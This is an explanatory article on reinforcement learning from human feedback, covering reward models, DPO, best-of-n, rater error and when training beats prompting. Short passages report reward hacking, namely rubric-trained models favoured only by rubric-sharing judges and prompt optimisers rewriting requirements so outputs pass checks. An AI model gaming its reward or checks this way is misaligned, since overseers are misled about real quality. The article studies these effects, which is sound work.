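# When Optimising a Learned Reward Model Helps, and When It Backfires

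## What a learned reward is and what counts as helping

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models using people's judgements of their outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the original model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method spread after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all trained with some form of it. It suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people who have read the original can say which of two summaries is better.

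The reward model's score predicts how raters would judge an output, and their judgments are sometimes a poor sign of what people want. Training on the score can therefore give people more of what they want, or it can produce outputs that score well but serve them worse. A small example is enough to show how to tell the two outcomes apart.

### One complaint letter, from prompt to trained model

A housing association receives complaint letters and wants a two-sentence summary of each for the staff who answer them. One tenant writes that her boiler broke three weeks ago and the engineer has twice failed to turn up. On the second page, she asks for a rent refund and says she will go to the ombudsman in fourteen days.

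A language model is a network that takes in text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. To write, a program draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole summary, so the model defines a probability distribution over every summary it could write for this letter. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation is called a policy. Here the letter is the situation and the summary is the action.

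The easiest way to get different summaries is to change the prompt to something like "two sentences; always state what the customer asks for and any deadline", perhaps with a few good examples added. This leaves the network unchanged. The prompted baseline is a model steered only by such instructions or examples.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training pipeline in three phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good summaries of letters and the network learns to imitate them. The resulting network normally serves as the reference policy, the fixed baseline for measuring later drift. In the second phase, the reference policy writes two summaries of the same letter and a rater marks the better one. The reward model learns from many such comparisons. The third phase is reinforcement learning, in which a copy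 of the reference policy writes summaries of new letters, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the copy to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives the standard reasons for continuing to train after the imitation phase. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response to imitate. People often find it much easier to choose between two drafts than to write the ideal one.

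### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is usually built from a language model. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, describes how engineers add a small linear layer that converts the network's final internal state into one number. The network takes in the letter and a summary together, and that number is the score.

What ties the scores to the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If summary A has score rA and summary B has score rB, then

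P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), which is 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. In the second case, the adjustment pulls the two scores together or reverses them.

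Only the differences between these scores matter. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so "this summary scored 4.2" carries no information by itself. And since each comparison concerns two responses to the same prompt, we cannot tell from the data how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained policy.

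The 73% is ambiguous. It could mean that every rater wavers between A and B, or that 73 raters in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. The formula treats these cases alike because it assumes that all raters share one set of underlying preferences. Liu and colleagues expect real data to violate this assumption. The formula also rules out cycles, because it gives each option a single number. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, when different qualities decide different pairings.

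### What the training maximises

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to make the average score as high as possible. Practitioners almost always subtract something first:

objective = average reward − weight × KL divergence from the reference policy

KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. For each summary the new policy writes, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference, then take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over everything the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A divergence of 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms) means that the new policy's outputs are typically about 2.7 times likelier under it than under the reference.

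The penalty is used because the reward model learned from the reference policy's outputs and is most likely to be accurate near them. Rafailov and colleagues give this reason and add that the penalty keeps answers varied and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring one.

This objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Fix one prompt, differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each response, and require the probabilities to sum to one. The result is that the logarithm of each new probability equals the logarithm of the old one, plus reward divided by weight, plus a constant. In other words,

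new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / weight) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, absurdly, that only three summaries of the tenant's letter were possible:

| Summary | Reference probability | Reward | New probability, weight 1 | New probability, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler only | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% |
| Boiler and missed visits | 30% | 1 | 38% | 27% |
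| Boiler, refund request and deadline | 10% | 2 | 34% | 66% |
| *Average reward* | 0.50 | | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| *KL divergence (nats)* | 0 | | 0.30 | 1.06 |

At weight 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Halving the weight squares them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 1 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring summary 73 to 27, which is odds of 2.72 to 1. At weight 1 the policy shifts its odds between the two summaries by the same factor. At weight 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so the policy almost always favours the higher-scoring summary, even though only about 73% of raters would prefer it.

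The formula also shows that this kind of training only redistributes probability among responses the reference model could already produce, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. Real language models give almost no response a probability of exactly zero, though, and a small enough weight can make a very rare response much more likely.

Nobody computes the solution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Instead, people usually use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and moves the policy in small steps towards the solution.

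### Best-of-n and DPO

Best-of-n uses the reward model without training the policy. It draws n summaries from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It also gains reward by drifting from the reference policy. The usual formula for its KL divergence is log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 nats for 16 draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this expression as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far lower. If the model can write only two summaries, each half the time, even a thousand draws can at most pick the better one every time. That is a divergence of 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. Best-of-n is therefore closely related to the penalised objective but does not solve it exactly. *The Asymptotics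 of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the same bound to work out how far the two differ as outputs grow long.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the exact solution and runs it backwards. If the new probabilities follow from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the new probabilities:

reward = weight × log(new probability / reference probability) + weight × log Z

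Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses to that prompt. At weight 1 in the table, the third summary went from 10% to 34%, a log ratio of 1.23, and the first went from 60% to 28%, a log ratio of −0.77. These log ratios differ by 2, as do the two summaries' rewards.

So DPO needs no separate scorer. It replaces the scores with the log ratios and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with the same penalty used to train a reward model. This is far simpler to run, but DPO in its basic form learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning keeps scoring the policy's current outputs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, gives that as its reason for preferring reinforcement learning to DPO. Bad data is still a problem for DPO, because it also fits a reward to the raters' marks,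 but stores that reward inside the policy.

### Label error and fitting error

The method starts with people's intent, meaning what they would want from the summary if they understood it and its consequences. Raters express that intent, more or less faithfully, as comparisons. The reward model learns from the comparisons to give a score, called the proxy reward because it stands in for intent. Training then shifts the policy towards whatever the proxy reward favours.

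Liu and colleagues write the true value of a response as the learned reward plus an error. It pays to split that error in two:

intent − proxy reward = (intent − raters' judgement) + (raters' judgement − proxy reward)

The first bracket is label error. A rater with ninety seconds per letter reads the first page, sees two fluent summaries and picks the smoother one, which leaves out the refund and the deadline. The mark matches what the rater thought, but the chosen summary doesn't give the tenant and the member of staff what they need.

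The second bracket is fitting error. Here the raters read to the end and would have caught the missing deadline, but the reward model learned something else from their choices. This can easily happen because a comparison carries so little information. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, says that this was true at its last update, and advises checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer, which is more accurate but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these qualities mattered. The reward model can learn that accuracy mattered only from other comparisons, in which the more accurate answer is not also the longer and more cautious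 one.

Fitting error and label error need different remedies. More comparisons from the same hurried raters will reduce fitting error but not label error. The usual test of a reward model, which is how often it predicts comparisons held back from training, also misses label error, because a model that reproduced the raters' judgements perfectly would reproduce their mistakes too. The test measures fitting error only on the kinds of response that raters saw, and Liu and colleagues stress that optimisation pushes a policy towards responses that were rare or absent in that data.

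### Other sources of reward in 2026

Developers now use learned human-preference rewards alongside other kinds of reward, and in recipes from the past year the learned rewards are often the smaller part. Where a program can check the answer, by running tests on code or verifying a proof, developers mostly use that check instead. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, reinforcement learning from such checks is the primary stage, and RLHF comes late, to improve instruction-following and the quality of interaction. A script can confirm that a summary has two sentences and mentions fourteen days, but not that it is fair to the tenant. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the choice as one between checks that are reliable but need a checkable outcome and preference models that apply broadly but can be opaque. Where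 programs can't check the answer, the single-score reward model now competes with AI judges and rubrics (lists of explicit criteria, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes an AI judge marking one by one). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, with the Chinese company DeepSeek replacing single-score models entirely with rubrics and a judge that reasons before it scores, and using only a small set of human annotations. Rufus-Air still trains against an open single-score model, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a reasoning judge trained on human preference data. Most of these systems still use human comparisons, though sometimes less directly than before.

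### What counts as helping

Training has helped if the optimised model beats the best prompted baseline in an evaluation that the training did not use. A convenient measure is the win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the optimised model wins. It should be above one half.

A rise in proxy reward shows that the optimiser works, but it is not evidence that optimisation has helped. The reference policy is itself a candidate solution to the training objective, with a KL penalty of zero. The best solution must do at least as well on that objective, so its average reward must exceed the reference policy's by at least the penalty weight times the KL divergence between the two policies. This holds for any reward. If every possible summary were given a fixed random score, successful training would still raise the average score.

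A better-organised reward still needs to be checked by an outside judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after training on rubric scores. AI judges marking by the rubric preferred the trained model, while AI judges without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria that a response meets by including something. The result shows that the verdict can reverse depending on whether the judge shares the training signal, but it does not settle which version people would prefer.

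"A judgement that training did not use" should also mean more than fresh labels. New raters given the same ninety seconds and the same instructions will make the same mistakes as the old ones, and will approve a policy that has learned to write smooth summaries without deadlines. Their labels can expose fitting error, but to catch label error the housing association needs something closer to intent, such as whether staff who work from the summary answer everything the tenant asked for. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes using human preference data to check whether benchmark gains make for a better experience, which is the right kind of check as long as the same preferences did not also supply the reward.

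People tend to skip the other half of the definition, the prompted baseline, because they already have the reference policy to compare against. In the table above, training at weight 0.5 raised the share of summaries with the refund and the deadline from 10% to 66%. Suppose that adding "always state what the customer asks for and any deadline" to the prompt would have raised it to 80%. Then the training improved on the reference policy by a wide margin but still left the tenant worse off than a line of instructions would have.

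## Choosing between a prompt and a learned reward

Trying a prompt takes almost no effort, so the case for RLHF depends on how often training works better than a good prompt. OpenAI compared the two when it built InstructGPT, and training worked clearly better. But that was in 2022, with a kind of model that few people now prompt directly, and the gap is much smaller in more recent comparisons.

### A first round of preference training

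In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters that had learned only to continue text from the internet. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. They also ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from every pair within each ranking. PPO then trained the policy on 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no human labels.

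On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time. Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it continues text, so it may not answer a request. When asked for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story requests. A few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the request, narrowed the gap, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time.

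That is a large margin, but only modest effort went into the few-shot prompt. Two of the researchers spent an hour each writing candidates, and the team kept the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest. The test requests also came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues think probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the test on requests that customers had written for GPT-3 and got much the same results, but they left out the few-shot prompt because those requests already suited GPT-3.

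The 71% also mixes the effects of demonstrations and the reward model. The contractors most preferred the models trained against the reward model, followed by the model trained on demonstrations alone, few-shot GPT-3 and plain GPT-3. InstructGPT beat the demonstration-only model 73.4 ± 2% of the time. This is the best evidence in the study for the learned reward itself, because both models were trained on the same demonstrations. We can't subtract one win rate from another to find what the demonstrations added, because win rates against different opponents aren't additive. InstructGPT did slightly better against the demonstration-only model than against the lower-ranked few-shot GPT-3, although the margins of error overlap, so this difference may be noise.

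Contractors who had labelled none of the training data gave similar verdicts, so the policy had not merely learned the quirks of its own raters. But neither group had written the prompts, so both could misread what a customer wanted.

DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent for factual questions, is a useful extra comparison because its developers also tried the reward model without training the policy. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote a prompt by hand for Chinchilla, an untuned model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt demonstrated good dialogue, and they revised it as they saw how the model behaved. They then trained one reward model to predict which reply raters would prefer and another to predict whether a conversation broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice".

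Their reranked version used best-of-n with n = 8. The program generated four replies without web searches and four based on them, scored all eight with both reward models, and showed the user the highest-scoring reply. In the main test, raters chose between a reply from the system under test and replies from two prompted versions, so three equally good systems would each be chosen a third of the time. Reranking raised the preference rate of the prompted model, a model fine-tuned on the preferred replies, and the model trained with RL. The combination of RL and reranking did best, and it broke the rules in only 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

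Training did not improve everything. Raters judged 70% of the prompted model's evidence-backed answers plausible and supported when it chose whether to search, compared with 68% for an RL version that picked between two candidates and 78% for the best system. When Glaese and colleagues trained on the preference reward alone, raters liked the replies much more, but the model broke the rules more often. Violations fell only when they also used the rule reward and conversations designed to provoke violations.

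### Matching tuned models with a few examples

Both of these teams put much less work into the prompt than into the training. Lin and colleagues, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), focused on the prompt. They first compared Meta's untuned Llama-2-7B with the version Meta had trained with RLHF. At 77.7% of positions, the token the tuned model chose was also the one the untuned model ranked as most likely. Many of the differences were in phrasing words such as "However" and "Here", or in refusals. They concluded that tuning mostly changes style, and that a prompt could therefore replace it. But a small share of tokens can matter a great deal, such as the few words in a summary of the tenant's letter that mention the deadline.

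Their 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, contains general instructions and three example answers in a friendly, structured style. AI judges scored its outputs on 1,000 varied questions. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) then compared URIAL with tuned models on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which each conversation has an opening question and a follow-up. Three models appear in both studies. Each cell below gives the untuned model's score with URIAL, then the score of its developer's tuned version.

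| Model | Mixed questions (out of 5) | MT-Bench opening question (out of 10) | MT-Bench follow-up (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 / 4.47 | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 4.63 / 4.44 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 / 4.67 | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On single questions, they agree on which version is better for each of the three models. The tuned versions do better on follow-ups, and for the six other models that Zhao and colleagues tested, they also do better on the opening question. Llama-3-70B, for example, scored 7.71 with URIAL, while its tuned version scored 8.96. Averaged over both turns, the tuned version scored higher in all nine pairs.

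Some of the gap arises because URIAL's examples are single exchanges, which don't show the model how to handle a follow-up. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, which made the model always pick the most likely next token and discouraged repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening questions, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt.

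This dispute is mostly about demonstrations. Llama's tuned versions were trained on both demonstrations and preferences, so we can't tell how much of their lead came from the reward model. Zhao and colleagues compared prompting with supervised fine-tuning, using the same high-quality example answers for both. With small datasets, the two methods scored almost identically on opening questions, but fine-tuning did clearly better on follow-ups. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30.

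### A further round for a model that is already tuned

All of these comparisons start from an untuned model. Most people now prompt a model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which has already had preference training. They need to know whether another round of training, on their own preference comparisons, would add anything that a prompt couldn't.

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) tested something close to this choice. It compared two ways of adapting Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions. The first was to give it a prompt based on 20 comparisons drawn at random from a dataset. A second model proposed rules that explained why the preferred responses were better. A program then merged duplicate rules, tested the rest on held-out comparisons and ranked those that passed. Another step turned the rules into a paragraph of standing instructions,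 150 to 300 words long. The second way was to train the same Qwen model with DPO on 1,000 comparisons.

GLM-5.1, an AI judge unrelated to the other models in the main test, compared the outputs on 100 new instructions per dataset, or 44 for the smallest dataset. It judged each pair three times, with the order of the outputs varied, and the majority verdict counted. "Original" below means Qwen with neither the compiled prompt nor DPO.

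| Dataset | Prompt beats original | DPO beats original | Prompt beats DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions from Stack Exchange | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Correct code | 71% | 67% | 82% |
| Resisting misconceptions | 64% | 61% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| Secure code | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| Therapy responses | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| General helpfulness | 55% | 70% | 58% |

The prompt beat DPO on all six specialised datasets, but these results don't fit well with how often each system beat the original. On the Stack Exchange questions, the prompt beat the original 66% of the time and DPO beat it 71% of the time. If each system had a single underlying score, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the prompt would beat DPO about 44% of the time, but it won 83%. Averaged over all seven datasets, the prompt and DPO beat the original almost equally often, at 70% and 71%. The table is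 therefore decent evidence that a prompt compiled from 20 comparisons can perform about as well as this DPO run, and weaker evidence that it is better.

On general helpfulness, whether the prompt beats DPO depends on the judge. In an earlier run, Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, gave the prompt a 29% win rate over DPO. GLM-5.1 gave it 58%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 67%, which is consistent with a tie. Gemma had also proposed the rules behind the prompt, so any bias towards its own work should have raised the 29% figure. GLM-5.1's verdicts on general helpfulness were also inconsistent. When it compared three outputs in pairs, its verdicts formed a cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) about a quarter of the time, which is the rate expected from random verdicts.

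Krishnan and colleagues checked GLM-5.1 against the datasets' own labels. It matched 14 of 20 labels in mathematics, 12 of 20 on misconceptions and 26 of 40 on Stack Exchange. Random guessing would match at least 12 of 20 about a quarter of the time, so the misconceptions result is not clearly above chance, although they describe all three results that way. On therapy responses, the judge gave no usable verdict for around 70% of the pairs. The researchers ran no human study, so nobody knows whether people would prefer the prompt's outputs to DPO's, or whether the judge was responding to the qualities that the original labels recorded. Several AI judges would reveal some disagreements like the one between Gemma and GLM-5.1, but judges that agree could still share the same mistake.

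The prompt also had more chances to succeed than DPO, which got only one recipe. The researchers tried different sample sizes, ways of choosing comparisons and writing styles for the prompt, and kept the settings that won most often against DPO. For each dataset, they then reported the best of three rule-proposing models, although this made little difference on average. Over five datasets, prompts written as a paragraph beat DPO 70% of the time on average, while numbered lists of the same kind of rules beat it only 47% of the time. On misconceptions, going from 20 comparisons to 30 cut the prompt's win rate from 93% to 27% under the Gemma judge. A team that compiles one prompt and ships it without checking could easily get a bad one.

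### Over-tuned prompts

A prompt can overfit its data, just as a trained network can. For example, one of the numbered lists for general helpfulness includes a rule to give specific food recommendations and avoid non-food items. That rule presumably came from a comparison about food, and it doesn't belong in instructions for every kind of request.

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) examines a related problem in prompts that programs rewrite automatically. Its own method, developed at Distyl AI, needs only a starting prompt and a description of good output. An AI judge compares the outputs of two prompts, without seeing the prompts, and explains its choice. Another model uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool of prompts. The process runs for 15 rounds.

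On nine reasoning tasks with known answers, GPT-4o averaged 71% with a bare prompt, 83% with worked examples and 87.5% with PrefPO's prompts. When PrefPO had no access to the correct answers during optimisation, its prompts still reached 84%. The study didn't compare prompts with training, but it shows how much improving a neglected prompt can raise accuracy.

The researchers then used 148 prompts with strict, checkable instructions, and asked a separate AI judge, whose verdicts no human checked, whether the rewritten prompts gamed the requirements. It flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of those from TextGrad, an optimiser that repeatedly revises a prompt using AI criticism. In one case, TextGrad turned a request for at least 50 sentences into a request for exactly 65. The output would pass the check, but the user hadn't asked for that length. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original,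 unoptimised prompts, so its percentages are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute rates.

Singhal and colleagues found that telling the rewriting model to make minimal changes cut the flagged share to 31%, but also cut the share of prompts that passed all 20 runs from 82.4% to 75.7%. The instruction works much like the KL penalty in RLHF. Both sacrifice some measured performance to stay close to a starting point that people understood.

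### Conditions that favour training

The strongest reason to train is that nobody can put the preference into words. A prompt can only include what a person or program has written down, but training can pick up a pattern that no one has described. In Krishnan and colleagues' general-helpfulness test, the compiled prompt barely improved on the original model, while DPO improved on it 70% of the time. They explain this by saying that twenty comparisons about unrelated requests don't reduce to one short set of rules. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one dataset, on which the judge gave inconsistent verdicts.

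It is also hard to tell in advance which preferences rules will fail to capture. The compiled prompt did well on therapy, which sounds like a matter of feel, though the judge gave a verdict on only a minority of those pairs. A direct test is to write the rules, count how many each response satisfies, and check whether the count predicts held-out comparisons. In the spec-learning study, the count correctly predicted 96% of therapy comparisons but only 69% of those from Stack Exchange. The Stack Exchange prompt still beat DPO by the widest margin in the table, so although a high score is encouraging, a low one doesn't show that a prompt will fail.

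People recognise quality more easily than they can describe it, but this is mainly a reason to collect comparisons. Spec learning fed comparisons into a prompt, so difficulty in describing quality is no longer, on its own, a reason to train. None of these studies measured how hard the raters found it to describe what they wanted. The closest evidence is InstructGPT's few-shot prompt, but two hours of writing is a poor test of what careful description could achieve.

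Training also needs some good responses, because an algorithm that learns from sampled responses can only reinforce the ones it samples. If 10% of summaries mention both the refund and the deadline, 16 draws have a 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81% chance of including at least one that does. If 1% do, the chance is 15%. Sparrow is consistent with this, since picking the best of several replies helped even when the policy was only prompted. Sparrow and InstructGPT also both started RL from a model already trained on good examples. When good responses are very rare, better instructions or demonstrations should come first, because they make such responses common enough to be sampled and rewarded.

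The choice also depends on the available labels. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain at least 200,000 pairs, although pairs from the same ranking provide much of the same information. Gains depend on the volume of data, but the spec-learning results show that 1,000 comparisons can be enough for DPO to change a tuned model noticeably. Krishnan and colleagues don't recommend replacing training with their method when thousands of labels are available. Coverage seems to matter too. Sparrow did worse on rules for which the team had collected less data, including those on stereotypes and medical advice, though its web searches also turned up material that seemed to support bad answers. A team with a few dozen comparisons should probably use them to improve and test a prompt.

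### What a long prompt costs

Heavy use favours training because a prompt adds tokens to every call. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt has 1,500 tokens and that input costs $2 per million tokens. The prompt costs 1,500 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.003 a call. If $100,000 of labels would let a team train the behaviour into the model and drop the prompt, the team would recover that cost after $100,000 / $0.003, or about 33 million calls. A service that handles 100,000 calls a day would make that many in eleven months, while a housing association with 200 letters a day would need more than 450 years.

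The sum leaves out several things that favour the prompt. Training requires computing, engineers and evaluation as well as labels, and the team may have to pay to host its own model. Computing may be the smaller part of the cost. InstructGPT's RL run used less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. A trained model usually still needs some instructions, so training rarely eliminates all 1,500 tokens. If the team later changes its base model, it can try the old prompt on the new one straight away, but it has to repeat the training.

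The prompt might also be cheaper than the example assumes. URIAL's text is the same for every call, so a provider can store the computation and reuse it. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the break-even point rises to 333 million calls. The prompts that Krishnan and colleagues compiled are also shorter. At URIAL's ratio of about 1.5 tokens to a word, even a 300-word prompt takes only 450 tokens, which at the normal price breaks even at 111 million calls.

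But the most important omission is the quality of the output. Suppose the trained model's summaries saved staff ten cents' worth of time per letter compared with the best prompt's. The labels would then pay for themselves after a million letters, even with no saving on tokens. If the trained model's summaries were slightly worse, no volume of letters would justify the training. For most teams, then, measuring the difference in quality is more useful than estimating token costs precisely.

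### Best-of-n as a cheap trial

Best-of-n gives a team an early estimate of that difference, and the first part of the trial doesn't need a reward model. Using the best available prompt, the team draws eight responses to each of about 100 realistic requests and asks careful judges to pick the best of each eight. Different judges then compare each pick with one fresh response to the same request, without knowing which is which. For the housing association, the judges should have read the whole letter and know what staff need from a summary.

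If the picks don't win clearly, the model isn't producing better responses often enough for a choice among eight to help. A reward model is unlikely to choose better than careful people did, so the team should work on the prompt or collect demonstrations. If the picks do win, the team can train a reward model on a modest set of comparisons, let it choose among 16 new responses to each request and repeat the blind test. Generating 16 responses of 200 tokens for 100 requests takes 320,000 tokens, which cost far less than the labels.

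If the people's picks win and the reward model's picks don't, better responses exist, but label error or fitting error keeps them from scoring highest. RL would optimise the policy for the same faulty score, so the team should fix the labels or the reward model before running it.

A team whose reward model passes may still not need RL. As Glaese and colleagues point out, reranking uses extra compute for every reply, while RL uses a lot of compute in training but adds none per reply. With 200 letters a day, drawing 16 summaries of each means 3,200 short outputs, which the housing association could easily afford. A service with millions of users has a much better reason to train the improvement into the policy. It would still need to increase the optimisation gradually, because choosing among 16 responses changes the model's outputs only slightly, and a reward model that works for small changes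 can fail for larger ones.

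## Choosing who judges and what they compare

Before training a reward model, a team has to decide what raters should do with each response, who the raters should be, how many should see each item, and which prompts and responses to show them. In most studies, two raters who see the same pair of responses disagree about 30% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differences in taste, and extra votes can fix only the carelessness. The worst errors may be ones that all the raters make, since these don't show up as disagreement.

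### Comparisons, ratings and corrections

Most teams ask raters to choose between two responses. This way, raters don't have to agree on what "4 out of 5" means, and their choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly. But a choice doesn't show whether either response was good. If both summaries of the tenant's letter omit the deadline, the rater still has to pick one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from Nvidia, let raters answer "neither response is valid" and excluded any pair for which even one rater did.

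Ratings do show when both responses are bad. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier Nvidia dataset, raters scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. But one person's 3 may be another's 4. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo showed raters two outputs together but had them score each separately, because earlier research had found that raters agree most when they see several outputs and give each an absolute rating.

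A rater can also correct a response. If the rater's only edit to a summary is to add a missing deadline, it is obvious why the edited version is better than the original. But correcting takes longer than choosing. It also means the reward model learns partly from human-written text while the policy's outputs are machine-written, and that difference can matter. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic reward models trained only on model-written responses. One of them, tested on a human-written pair, scored a polished but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections far above an honest "I don't know".

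Annotators agree more often on simple yes-or-no questions than on comparisons. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), two annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable and 72% of the time on which of two answers was better, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Chance agreement may explain some of the difference. If two people each marked 85% of answers acceptable at random, they would agree about 75% of the time.

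Many teams also ask raters how strong their preference is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest grade of preference. However, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried filtering OpenAI's data by raters' confidence in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including.

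### How often raters agree

Stiennon and colleagues hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. In the training data, two of these labelers chose the same summary 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On a subset of summaries that all came from one model, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed together.

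For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6 ± 1.5% agreement among the contractors who labelled the training data and 77.3 ± 1.3% among a second group who hadn't. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better raters. Bai and colleagues found lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. They let the workers interpret "helpful" for themselves and selected them for the quality of their conversations with the model, without checking agreement.

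Later datasets look similar. Students judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately for *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements per item from screened annotators, and *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 samples. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports.

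| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors with each other, two groups | 73% and 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowd workers | 63% |
| *RMB* | Students, on helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | Students, on harmlessness | 86% |
| *HREF* | Screened annotators with each other | 67% |
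| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | nearly 80% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Experts with each other | 71% |

The tasks and the rules for counting ties differ between rows, so a gap of a few points means little. Still, agreement on general quality has not risen much above 70 to 80% in six years, even with better models and more specialised raters. This may be partly because better models produce pairs of responses that are harder to tell apart.

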